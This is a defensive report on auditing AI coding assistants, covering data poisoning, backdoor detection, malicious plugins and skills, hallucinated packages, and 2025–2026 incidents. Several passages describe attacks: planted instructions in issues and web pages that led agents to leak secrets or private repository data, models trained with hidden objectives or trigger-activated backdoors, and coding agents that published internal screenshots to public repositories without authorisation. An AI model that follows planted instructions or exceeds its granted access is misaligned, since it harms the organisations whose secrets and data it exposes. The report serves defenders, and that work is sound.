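Provenance is a record of where data came from and what happened to it. The NSA and its partners recommend keeping this record in a signed database that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone alter old ones. Whoever changes the data should sign the change. If the database fails its check before a training run, the developer should stop and look for the cause.

This advice is practical for data that an organisation controls. A company that further trains (fine-tunes) a model on its own code can follow all of the advice, and should, because anyone who can edit that code can influence the model.

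Web data is much harder to trace. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, so the content can change after the curator has reviewed it. A hash taken at the time of the review lets later users discard anything that has changed. But text collected automatically from across the web often has no curator and no reviewed original to compare it with. The agencies advise organisations not to use such data for now if they can't check it properly. This advice hardly helps the buyer of a coding assistant, because language models depend heavily on web text and the buyer can't remove it.

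The AISVS draft requires a model's record to include checksums (codes that work like hashes) of its training data, but only at level 3. A supplier could therefore meet this chapter's level 2 requirements without showing which data went into which model.

### When a hosted model changes

The software platform GitLab may update the models behind its AI features with no notice to customers beyond a change in its documentation, according to its *Model Migration Process*. GitLab evaluates a new model first, then gradually moves users to it, starting with a small share. Two developers at different companies could be using different models on the same day without knowing it. Gradual release lets GitLab go back quickly if something breaks, but its published process doesn't mention prompt injection. This is a gap because resistance to prompt injection varied greatly between models in Anthropic's September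 tests.

A service can also change while the weights stay the same. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, lists new serving software, different request routing, and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. At level 2, the AISVS draft requires suppliers to repeat their safety tests after quantisation. It also has four requirements for customers of hosted models.

| Draft requirement | Level | What the assessor verifies |
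|---|---|---|
| 3.5.1 | 1 | The organisation lists each hosted model with its provider, version if available, and any fallback models |
| 3.5.2 | 2 | A change of model, version or routing leads to a new security evaluation before high-risk use continues |
| 3.5.3 | 2 | Logs record the exact model identifier that the provider returned, or that it returned none |
| 3.5.4 | 3 | If the provider doesn't disclose enough about the model or its changes, the system stops or someone must approve its use |

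Customers can meet the second requirement only if they know about the change. FINOS's *AI Model Version Pinning*, a draft control from a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends fixing and recording an exact version of each model so that the provider's changes don't go unnoticed. Whether this is possible depends on the service. According to Envoy AI Gateway's *Model Name Virtualization*, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service returns the exact version with each response. One of Amazon's interfaces returns no model name, but it offers only frozen versions, so customers can record the version they requested.

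Pinning a model version works only until the provider retires it. GitLab aims to finish replacing a model at least two to four weeks before its provider withdraws it. Many coding assistants don't let the customer choose an exact version.

NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend testing each new version before approving it, and also testing periodically. For a hosted assistant, the periodic tests matter more because the supplier may not announce a change. Running a small, fixed set of injection tests every week with the same settings would be a reasonable way to notice unannounced changes.

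### How little poisoned data is enough?

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how a model behaves. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on how much planted material an attacker needs. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

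An attacker needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents, about 250, for the largest models as for the smallest, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Those 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If the attack had required a fixed share of the data, the largest models would have needed about 5,000 poisoned documents.

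Five months earlier, the NSA and its partners had suggested adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned samples when there were few of them. The experiment weakens that advice, because it used very few poisoned samples and the larger models' extra clean training data didn't prevent the attack.

The result doesn't show that 250 documents could make a coding assistant write insecure code. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the leading models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers said they didn't know whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. Commercial developers also train their models further after this stage, which might weaken or remove a planted behaviour.

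There is less evidence about real attacks. In their March 2026 revision, NCSC-NZ and its partners write that hostile actors are already poisoning training data, and that research from 2025 found several organisations had been victims. They don't name the organisations or describe the effects, so this is weak evidence of how common or serious the problem is. There is better evidence that attackers have the opportunity to poison data. The NSA's guidance cites an analysis in which attackers could have poisoned as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia, far more than 250 pages. None of these sources documents a poisoned model in a commercial coding assistant.

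### Can an audit find a hidden behaviour?

An audit can sometimes find a hidden behaviour, but it can't yet show that a model has none. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives a particular trigger, so ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor. Running more of these tests doesn't help much, because an attacker would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try.

Watching for changes in performance has a similar weakness, since a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses it. The NSA and its partners suggest that gradual changes probably come from shifts in the input data, while abrupt ones are more likely to come from an attack. With a hosted model, however, an abrupt change may only mean that the supplier has released an update.

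Auditors do better with access to a model's weights and training data. In an exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams tried to discover it. The three teams with this access succeeded. The fourth could only send the model requests, as a customer would, and failed. The exercise tested a single model, and the teams knew they were looking for something worrying, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

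In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in downloadable language models. Microsoft doesn't present it as a complete solution. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a hosted model. It also works best when a backdoor's trigger always produces the same output. A backdoor that made an assistant write subtly insecure code would probably be harder to find, because the code would differ from task to task.

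Customers without access to a model's weights can still compare its outputs with those of other models on the same problem. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend this as one way to expose a compromised model, but note that it takes more resources and may not be worthwhile for lower-risk uses. For a coding assistant, a second model from another supplier could review the first one's code, though both models might share a weakness if their suppliers trained them on the same poisoned web pages.

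An organisation therefore has to allow for hidden behaviour in its model, even after a clean audit. Permission limits help, as they do with prompt injection, but in both cases they don't stop the assistant from writing harmful code, so the organisation still needs to test and review the code.

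## How are plugins, tool servers, rules files and packages audited?

Reviewers check where each add-on comes from, read the instructions it gives the assistant, pin it to the reviewed version and watch for later changes. This is easier than auditing a model because most add-ons are text or code that a person can read. But a team may use dozens, many written by outsiders, and any of them may change after the review. In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan recommend vetting MCP servers and rules files as carefully as software libraries.

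### MCP servers

An MCP server can influence an assistant through its tool descriptions and replies, since both go into the prompt. It also acts with whatever credentials it holds. The reviewer therefore has to examine the server's text as well as its code.

OWASP recommends keeping a list of approved servers and tools, and not letting assistants find and connect to new servers without approval. The reviewer should read each tool description for hidden instructions. They should also check for tools with the same name, because a malicious server can use a familiar name to intercept calls meant for another server.

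OWASP advises storing a copy of each tool definition and comparing it with the current one, because an operator can rewrite a description after approval. For example, after a team approves a tool that fetches issues, the server's operator could add a sentence that asks for more data than the tool needs. The comparison would show the new sentence so that someone can review it. This works best before the assistant receives the new text, since a later alert may come too late. Gumbley and Ryan, writing when agentic assistants were still new, noted that MCP did not verify the integrity of tools by default, so a buyer should ask whether the product verifies it or leaves that to the customer.

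The operator of a remote server can change what a tool does without changing its description, so comparing the description with a stored copy won't detect the change. A team that runs the server itself can avoid this by pinning the version and reading the code.

Neither precaution covers a tool server's replies. Even a trustworthy server that fetches issues will pass on whatever a stranger wrote in them, so its replies need separate screening. OWASP also recommends checking what the assistant sends to a tool, in case it includes secrets.

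MCP servers can have ordinary software flaws too. OWASP's example is mcp-framework, a toolkit whose versions before 0.2.22 let anyone exhaust a server's memory. A reviewer who read only the tool descriptions would miss this kind of flaw, so the server's own components need the usual vulnerability checks.

### Plugins and skills

A skill is a folder of instructions for the assistant, often with scripts. A plugin can bundle skills with MCP servers, custom agents and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points. *After the Party* (2026) contrasts skills with software libraries, which provide code for a program to call. A skill's main content is ordinary language that shapes which actions the assistant takes and in what order. A scanner built for libraries may therefore miss a skill whose only harmful part is a paragraph of English.

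An approved skill could also undermine the other checks by bringing in packages that nobody approved. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* describes how marketplace skills can give an assistant instructions for managing a project's packages.

According to Red Hat (2026), Claude Code plug-ins run outside any sandbox and inherit all the user's permissions. Red Hat also warns that there is no automated defence against malicious text in an otherwise legitimate skill, so someone has to read the skill.

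Reviewers usually start with a plugin's origin. Some marketplaces mark verified publishers, but this is limited evidence that a plugin is safe. In June 2026 JetBrains, which makes code editors, remotely disabled 15 compromised plugins from its marketplace and reminded users that its Verified Vendor badge confirms that a publisher's profile is authentic. A real company can still publish a harmful plugin or lose control of a good one. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* refers to 925 skills, already in use by 134,000 agents, that were hijacked through the repositories behind them. AIR sells security products for add-ons, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

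Pinning is the standard protection against later changes. GitHub lets a marketplace pin a plugin for its Copilot command-line tool to a commit hash, a 40-character code that identifies one snapshot of a repository, but doesn't require it. Red Hat describes plugin updates with no pin and no check of the contents, so a user who reruns the installation gets whatever is in the repository at that moment.

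Automatic updates can make a review out of date by the next session. Copilot's command-line tool updates plugins from its built-in marketplace whenever a session starts in a trusted folder, unless the user turns this off. Users can turn on automatic updates for other marketplaces, but a setting in a project's repository can't. An organisation can set a central policy that overrides the user's choices for particular plugins and marketplaces. A reviewer should check these settings as well as the plugins.

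The project's own skills need review too. If a project contains a skill with the same name as one in a plugin, Copilot's tool uses the project's copy and ignores the plugin's without warning, so a team could approve the plugin's skill but run the project's instead.

### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026, AIR disclosed that plugin pinning had failed in four of the main coding assistants: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Each assistant requested the pinned version of a plugin but didn't check that the files it received matched the pin. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code without the user clicking on anything, and the assistant would still report a clean installation of the reviewed version.

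A reviewer could have read the right code, approved it and recorded the right hash in a trustworthy marketplace. The mistake was in the last step, on the user's machine, which the reviewer had probably assumed would work. GitHub's documentation describes pinned installations as unaffected by later changes to the repository's branches, so a user who read it would have had no reason to doubt them.

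AIR argues that marketplaces can't fully fix the flaw because the assistant, not the marketplace, uses the pin to retrieve the files. A marketplace can reduce the risk by restricting which code hosts it accepts, but this doesn't help users of Gemini CLI. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes a short fix inside the assistant, which compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ.

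AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages on 27 September.

| Assistant | Fix | What the vendor made public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes don't mention the fix; Anthropic confirmed it to AIR |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | The list of changes includes verification of pinned plugins |
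| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no notice of a fix |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product for most users |

By 18 September, none of the four vendors had published a security advisory, according to a Hacker News report that Digital Matters cites. The flaw also had no CVE number, the identifier that security teams use to track known vulnerabilities. A company that relies on advisories and release notes to decide when to update would have seen no reason to install the Claude Code fix.

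AIR claims in its headline that the flaw affected "millions of agents", meaning agents that were vulnerable, whether or not anyone attacked them. An attacker also had to control the repository of a plugin the victim used, which is harder than posting an issue. But the hijacked skills show that control of a repository sometimes passes to someone else.

Pinning is still worth doing, because the owner of an unpinned plugin can change its code without any trick. Digital Matters recommends updating Claude Code and Codex, controlling who can add plugin sources, and knowing which repositories the pins refer to. Organisations can also store hashes of the reviewed files and have a script on each machine check the installed files against them, much as a signed manifest is used to check a model. Or they can copy reviewed plugins into a marketplace they run. GitHub's format lets a marketplace keep a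 plugin's files in its own repository, where an outside owner could not change them.

### How many public add-ons are malicious?

Estimates of the share of unsafe skills in public marketplaces range from fewer than two in 1,000 to about one in 20. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports the lowest figure, counting only skills whose behaviour confirmed they were malicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), an October study of two marketplaces, reports one of the highest. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned seven registries and then checked the flagged skills by hand. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites an earlier audit by Liu and colleagues that looked for vulnerabilities, which include careless mistakes as well as deliberate harm.

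| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 skills | Confirmation by behaviour | 157 malicious (0.16%) |
| *Beyond Maliciousness* | About 6,300 listings in two marketplaces | Static and runtime profiling | 206 malicious (3.3%) and 132 suspicious (2.1%) |
| *MalSkills* | Seven registries | Automated scan, then manual review | 620 flagged, 400 of them malicious |
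| Liu and colleagues, cited in *SkillProbe* | 31,132 skills | Static analysis with help from a model | 26.1% with at least one vulnerability |

The 0.16% figure is best read as a minimum, because a skill that nobody caught misbehaving may still be malicious. The higher rates probably include some false alarms, as manual review cleared more than a third of the skills flagged in the MalSkills scan. The rates may also change quickly, since one actor was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious activity reported in "Do Not Mention This to the User".

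Vulnerable skills are much more common than malicious ones in these samples. Liu and colleagues found that skills with executable scripts were 2.12 times as likely to be vulnerable as skills without them. A reviewer with little time could reasonably start with the skills that have scripts, although a skill without scripts can still contain harmful instructions.

A listing on a screened marketplace isn't proof of safety. The MalSkills researchers found 262 of their 400 malicious skills in three registries that advertise security checks. One of them, ClawHub, combines its own moderation with VirusTotal, a widely used malware scanner, and another, Skills.sh, uses three outside scanners. These results don't give a failure rate for the scanners, because they don't show how many malicious skills the scanners stopped. "After the Party" also notes that a registry's use of a scanner doesn't establish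 that the scanner's results are valid.

ClawHub also scans skills after publication, according to SkillProbe, so an early user may install one before the scan has finished. "Beyond Maliciousness" found that popular skills weren't reliably safer, since popularity went with more threats in one marketplace and fewer in the other. AIR says it built a malicious skill as a demonstration, and that the skill went viral and gave AIR control of more than 26,000 agents.

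Marketplaces do respond to reports, and they removed all 157 skills identified in "Do Not Mention This to the User". But deleting a listing only prevents new installations. Unless the vendor can disable installed copies remotely, as JetBrains did, each organisation has to find and remove its own. To do that, it needs an up-to-date list of who uses what, which it can keep in a bill of materials.

### Rules files

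A rules file can tell the assistant how to write code, which tests to run, how to handle errors and which files to ignore. Since the assistant reads it in every session, one bad line can weaken code for months.

OWASP recommends reviewing changes to rules files as strictly as changes to the build pipeline. Many code hosts let a project name the people who must approve changes to particular files, and OWASP advises doing this for rules files. Otherwise, a reviewer asked to check a date fix might also approve a new line in AGENTS.md that they barely noticed. The approver should know what the assistant is allowed to do, since that determines how much harm a bad rule could cause.

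Existing files also need an audit, because a project may have acquired them before anyone considered them a risk. OWASP suggests looking for instructions that weaken security controls, turn off safety features or tell the assistant to skip certain kinds of file. Some characters are invisible in most editors, so a person can read the whole file and still miss part of what the model receives. An automatic scan for these characters takes little effort and is more reliable than a human reader.

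An automatic alert covers only the files on its list. Each product has its own file names and folders, and some let users refer to a custom prompt file with any name, so a team that adopts a second assistant must update the list. OWASP also recommends monitoring for new rules files, including any that the assistant creates.

Rules that look sensible are harder to audit. "Keep error handling simple" could be a style preference or a way to remove a safety check, and the approver may be unable to tell which. Aletheia's permission test can't distinguish the two because such a rule requests no extra access, so reviewers have to catch any harm in the finished code.

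### Packages the assistant suggests

Models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker registers a harmful package under the invented name, and any developer or agent that follows the suggestion installs it. This is possible because anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript, and neither reviews a first upload.

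*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports the best recent measurement of invented package names. Five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 gave 199,840 answers to programming questions. In November, Churilov checked the package names they suggested against the live registries in two rounds, counting a name as invented if no such package existed when the model produced it.

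| Model | Invented, Python | Invented, JavaScript | Invented, all package mentions | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

The models rank differently in the last two columns. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per package mention but the lowest per answer, mainly because it declined to answer or returned no usable code for nearly a third of the questions.

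In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found that commercial models invented package names at an average rate of 5.2%, and open models at 21.7%. In the newer study, the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, is level with the commercial models, but those have hardly improved on the best models of 2024. All five models in that study are older than the ones in the September system cards, so current rates may be lower. The models also answered single questions, whereas an agent that tries to install an invented package can correct itself when it gets an error, unless an attacker has registered the name and the install succeeds.

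The rate of invented names also varies with the type of request, and a single average can hide this difference. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested models that run on a developer's own computer and found rates of 0% to 10% for routine coding and 40% to 73% for questions designed to provoke invented names.

Attackers do watch for invented names and register them, as OWASP says, but Churilov's results suggest that this is rare. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months. At least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, and someone registered a malicious package under one invented name after the test. Churilov's list of names had accidentally been public for six months, but the published names were registered at the same rate as the unpublished ones.

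These figures imply that roughly one package mention in 2,500 would lead to a newly registered package, if 4% of mentions are invented and 1% of invented names are registered within six months. Not all of those packages would be harmful. The estimate assumes that common inventions are registered no more often than rare ones, but an attacker would prefer the common ones. All five models also invented 104 of the same names, so one registration could reach users of several products.

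### Checking a suggested package

Checking that a package exists doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name, so OWASP also recommends checking its download count, age and maintainers. It advises suspicion of packages that are less than 30 days old or whose only maintainer has published nothing else. An automatic rule can block packages below a minimum age, which gives other people time to discover harmful ones. But the rule also delays the use of good new packages and doesn't stop an old package that an attacker has taken over. A list of approved packages is stricter, but someone has to maintain it.

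Existence checks also raise false alarms, because the name in a program can differ from the name in the registry. For example, Python code imports the opencv-python package as cv2. Churilov's earlier list of 127 names supposedly invented by all five models included 26 valid names of this kind. Raj and Sahu's checker converts such names to their registry names before looking them up, then uses a classifier to assess the packages that exist.

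A real, reputable package may still have known flaws. Models learn from old code and often suggest versions that were current during training. OWASP recommends checking every suggested version against vulnerability databases and having the build pipeline reject those with known flaws. These checks can't find flaws that nobody has reported.

Some tools run these checks during installation. Checkmarx sells one for coding assistants that blocks an entire install command if any package in it is vulnerable. The user can accept the risk and approve that version for future use, but neither the user nor the agent can override a block on a package classed as malicious. This restriction is sensible because people readily approve requests. The tool scans only the packages named in the command, not their dependencies. A team that uses it also needs to scan the project's complete dependency list, since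 neither the developer nor the assistant may have chosen most of the packages there.

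## Would these checks have caught the incidents made public?

A permission review could have prevented the two best-documented attacks, but only the vendors could have done it, because the excessive access was in their own build pipelines. Customers could at most have reduced their exposure, mainly by waiting before installing new versions. Injection testing was directly relevant to only one of the four incidents below that reached real users. These judgements benefit from hindsight, since it is easier for a reviewer to identify a risky token after learning that an attacker used it.

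### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In July 2025, AWS released a version of the assistant's VS Code extension that contained an intruder's code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the intruder used a GitHub access token with excessive permissions, which was in the configuration of the service that builds the extension. The token let the intruder add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

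The added code was meant to call the Amazon Q command-line assistant on the customer's machine. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government vulnerability database, the code ran whenever the extension started, but a syntax error made the call fail. AWS found that the code had not changed any service or customer environment. Every check before release had failed to stop the code, and the attacker's own mistake prevented the harm.

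AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. It also told customers to remove every installed copy of 1.84.0, including copies that other developers had adapted. In the first wording of its notice, AWS described an unapproved change that someone had "attempted" and said that no end users were affected. It later revised the notice to confirm that customers had received the code. Someone who read only the first wording could easily have concluded that there was nothing to remove.

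A permission review at AWS should have found the token, since building an extension doesn't normally require the right to change its source code. Customers had no way to review that token. If the call had worked, limits on their own assistant's commands could have reduced the damage, but only if those limits also applied when another program started the assistant.

An injection test would have missed the attack because the hostile code was in the product, not in text that the assistant reads. Results for the previous version would not have revealed it, and a test of 1.84.0 would probably have looked normal because the call failed.

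Checking the publisher or a signature wouldn't have helped customers either, because AWS had published the release itself. Pinning the extension to an older, reviewed version would have kept 1.84.0 out until someone examined it, though the reviewer might still have overlooked the change. AWS published the hash of the bad version, so a customer with a good inventory could find most copies quickly. An inventory that listed only product names would have missed the adapted copies.

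### Cline, February 2026

Cline is another coding assistant. In December 2025 its developers set up an automated job in which Claude sorted the issues opened on Cline's GitHub page. Anyone could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands while analysing it.

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the release installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on the machines of people who hadn't asked for it. The rest of the package matched the previous version, and Cline says nobody took any user data. The company published a clean version about eight hours later. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The confirmed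 harm was small, but whoever held the token could have shipped something much worse.

The sorting job's permissions to read the code and write to issues look modest, but it shared a cache (stored files that speed up later jobs) with the job that published releases. This gave an attacker a route to the publishing credentials. Cline explains how someone could have used an injected issue to follow that route but doesn't document the theft itself, so injection is the likely but unproven first step.

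The security researcher Khan reported the flaw to Cline privately on 1 January and published it on 9 February, after Cline hadn't addressed the report for 39 days. Cline then removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and started to replace its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The management page showed no active tokens, so the staff believed they had finished, but the exposed token still worked eight days later.

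An injection test could have caught this if the testers had used the real settings and planted text in an issue. A low attack success rate might have been falsely reassuring, though, because the job was open to the public for 50 days and an attacker could have tried many issues. Khan's report gave Cline much the same warning a failed test would have, but it didn't prevent the attack because nobody acted on it in time.

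A permission review could have prevented the attack, but a superficial one would have passed the job, because the declared permissions did not let it change code or publish anything. The reviewer would also have had to notice the shell access and the shared cache, which is why the pipeline rules described earlier call for isolation as well as minimal permissions. Cline now says that giving a model shell access while it handles untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

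Cline will therefore make future automation of this kind read-only, with no shell access. Jobs that handle publishing credentials no longer use the cache, and npm releases no longer depend on a long-lived token. When Cline replaces a credential, it now has to test that the old one has stopped working.

The most useful precaution for customers would have been a rule against installing releases less than a day old. It would have kept out version 2.3.0, which Cline replaced within eight hours. Reading the source code would have revealed nothing, because the attacker changed only the published package. A check against vulnerability databases would have come too late, as the entry in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) dates from 19 February. Since version 2.4.0, each release has carried a signed statement linking it to a specific source commit, so customers can automatically reject any release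 that lacks this statement.

### Incidents later in 2026

Some of the harm in the second half of 2026 didn't involve an attacker. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reported on 30 September that the leak affected more than 300 organisations. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that developers had asked their assistants to show how a change looked before and after. GitHub's command-line program couldn't attach a picture to a proposed change, so the assistants put the screenshots in new public repositories and linked to them.

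The security company Glow found the images, which included customer billing records and an internal payments console. It also reproduced the behaviour in a laboratory. The images were exposed, but Glow's findings don't establish that anyone misused them.

The attack success rate in an injection test would not have revealed this incident, because nobody had planted instructions. But such a test also includes ordinary tasks without planted text. Testers who checked everything the assistant did in those runs, not just whether it finished the task, might have noticed a new public repository.

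A permission review would have been more reliable, since an assistant doesn't need to create public repositories to change code. Giving the assistant its own identity, limited to one repository, would have prevented it from using the developer's account to create them. In 93% of cases, the repository was under an employee's personal username, so a company that searches only its own GitHub organisation during the clean-up will miss most of the images. An audit of components would have missed the problem, because none of them was malicious.

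Another incident did involve an attacker. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) summarises research by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on a worm that infected more than 400 npm packages. The worm steals cloud keys and deployment secrets from developers' machines. It doesn't first get in through the AI coding assistant, but it sets itself to run again whenever a developer opens a project or starts a session with the assistant.

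Injection tests would miss this worm because it is ordinary code and doesn't need to mislead a model. The package checks described earlier might have kept it out, and reviewing changes to the assistant's settings files could have exposed how it got back in. Keeping production keys off developers' laptops would have left it less to steal.

Microsoft also confirmed two flaws in Copilot and its code editors during this period, and fixed both:

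| Flaw | Microsoft's description | Severity | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-41109, July | An injection flaw that could let an outsider bypass a security feature | 8.8 out of 10 | None |
| CVE-2026-81380, September | A command-injection flaw that could disclose information | 5.3 out of 10 | None |

The details come from copies of Microsoft's records in STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2026) and *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2026). In these records, "injection" means any input that a program mistakes for part of a command. Microsoft's short descriptions don't mention prompts, so the two flaws may not be prompt injections. Both have CVE numbers and official fixes, so a customer who tracks installed versions could find and update the affected machines.

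### A demonstration with the same entry point as Cline

*GitLost* (Levi) describes a demonstration by Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents. An outsider could post an issue in an organisation's public repository and get GitHub's Agentic Workflows to reveal data from its private repositories. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) dates the disclosure to July 2026 and reports no confirmed attack on a real organisation.

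The entry point was a public issue, as in the Cline case. The agents in the demonstration could read every repository in the organisation, so the danger was a leak, whereas Cline's job had a route to its releases. An injection test might have caught either problem. Restricting the agents to the public repository would have left them with nothing private to reveal, even if the model had followed the planted text every time.

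### Who has to fix an injection flaw?

In October 2026, the security company Adversa AI demonstrated a leak through GitHub's Copilot CLI, the command-line version of the assistant. The researchers ran it in autopilot mode, in which it carries out steps without asking the user, and asked it to read a web page containing planted instructions. According to Heaton, the contents of a file of production secrets reached the researchers' server 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed that they had left the machine.

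GitHub declined to treat this as a vulnerability. According to a 6 October report in The Register, its reason was that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content.

That fits the rules of GitHub's bug bounty, which rewards people who report flaws. GitHub doesn't reward reports that only show untrusted content influencing Copilot. A report may qualify if the attacker gains extra privileges, reaches another customer's data or another repository, or triggers an action without a confirmation that the product requires. Autopilot mode didn't require confirmation, and the user could already access the secrets, so Adversa's demonstration probably doesn't qualify, though the rules cover only rewards, not which flaws GitHub will fix.

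The planted greeting in the README would also be ineligible. GitHub says that it excludes an issue that influences what its agent does within the same repository, and that it expects people to review the agent's proposed changes.

GitHub has a reasonable argument. If the NCSC is right that prompt injection has no complete fix, a vendor that treated every successful injection as a vulnerability would always have unresolved vulnerabilities. The user had also turned off permission prompts, a safeguard that GitHub considers key.

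Adversa's findings weaken the part of the argument about user choice. One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, while two others refused. Adversa says the user "does not choose, and does not see" which model is in use when Copilot selects it automatically. So the user chose the page and the autopilot mode, but Copilot selected the model, which greatly affected the risk. A developer also can't know what a page contains before the assistant reads it, and asking for a summary does not authorize the assistant to send out a password file.

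Other vendors have treated flaws as security issues even when the attack depends on something the user does. In AWS's June notice, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), one of the flaws could run commands from a malicious project's settings, but only after the user said they trusted the project. AWS still gave the flaw a CVE number and fixed it. AWS also issued a security notice, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), about prompt injections that required the user to open a chat and deliberately access a malicious file.

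GitHub fixes some flaws that involve injection. *GitHub Copilot Flaw Allowed Silent Data Theft* (Underhill, 2025) reports that GitHub fixed a way to steal secrets and code from private repositories through Copilot Chat. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-29783* (2026), a flaw in Copilot CLI received a CVE number in March 2026 because a misled agent could get a harmful command past the check that classifies commands as read-only.

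These cases suggest that GitHub acts when one of its controls fails, and holds the user responsible when the control is off. But customers can't rely on this pattern. In February 2026, GitHub closed a report about Copilot CLI in one day. The report appears in PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI downloads and executes malware*. GitHub validated the findings, called them a known issue that did not pose "a significant security risk", and said it might make the feature stricter.

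### What to do without a vendor fix

An organisation that waits for GitHub to fix the leak Adversa found may wait indefinitely. If a vendor doesn't classify a problem as a vulnerability, there may be no CVE number for a scanner to match and no update to install. Plugin4Shell had no CVE number either, even though some vendors fixed it. A clean vulnerability scan is therefore weak evidence that a coding assistant is safe from injection.

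The organisation can still remove the conditions the attack needed. Heaton recommends keeping production secrets off developers' machines, turning on confirmation prompts when the assistant reads outsiders' text, and choosing the model instead of leaving it on automatic selection. Removing the secrets is the strongest measure because it works no matter which model is in use or how carefully the developer reads the prompts. Choosing a model that refused Adversa's attack is weaker, since a different attack might succeed against it.

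Some products have settings that help. Since 2 September, Copilot CLI has respected administrators' lists of excluded files for business and enterprise customers, according to GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026). GitHub says Copilot won't use these files as context, but commands the assistant runs may still be able to read them, so an organisation should test this with a dummy secret before relying on the setting.

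Customers can also limit the agent's network access. Tailscale makes software that links machines into private networks, which it calls tailnets. Heaton quotes the company on OpenAI's cloud version of Codex: "By default, Codex could reach nearly everything in your tailnet". Tailscale recommends giving the agent its own network identity and rules so that it doesn't inherit the access of whoever connected it.

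Before signing a contract, a buyer can also read a vendor's bounty rules to learn which limits the vendor is prepared to enforce. Under GitHub's rules, for example, the tool descriptions on its MCP server are advisory, so a permission review should not count a "read-only" label on one of those tools as a limit. GitHub instead enforces the access granted to the user's token, so the reviewer should narrow that access.

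### The cases against the three checks

An asterisk marks a verdict based on the vendor's account of the cause. The other verdicts are the author's reading of the published facts.

| Case | Confirmed harm | Injection testing | Permission review | Component audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | AWS distributed malicious code, which failed to work | Missed | Prevented, if AWS had reviewed the token* | Limited, if customers had pinned an earlier version |
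| Cline, February 2026 | Unwanted software in a release with about 4,000 downloads | Possibly prevented, if Cline had tested with issues and acted on the result | Prevented, if Cline had examined the shell access and shared cache* | Prevented for customers who delayed new releases by a day |
| Public screenshots, September 2026 | More than 13,000 internal images exposed | Missed by the attack success rate; possibly visible in ordinary test runs | Prevented | Missed |
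| npm worm, October 2026 | More than 400 infected packages and theft of secrets | Missed | Limited | Possibly prevented |
| Microsoft's two Copilot flaws, July and September 2026 | None known | Uncertain | Uncertain | Limited, by finding and updating affected versions |
| GitLost, July 2026 (demonstration) | None confirmed | Possibly prevented | Prevented | Missed |
| Copilot CLI leak, October 2026 (demonstration) | None in the test | Possibly prevented, if testers had tried every model the product could select | Prevented, if no secrets were within reach | Missed |
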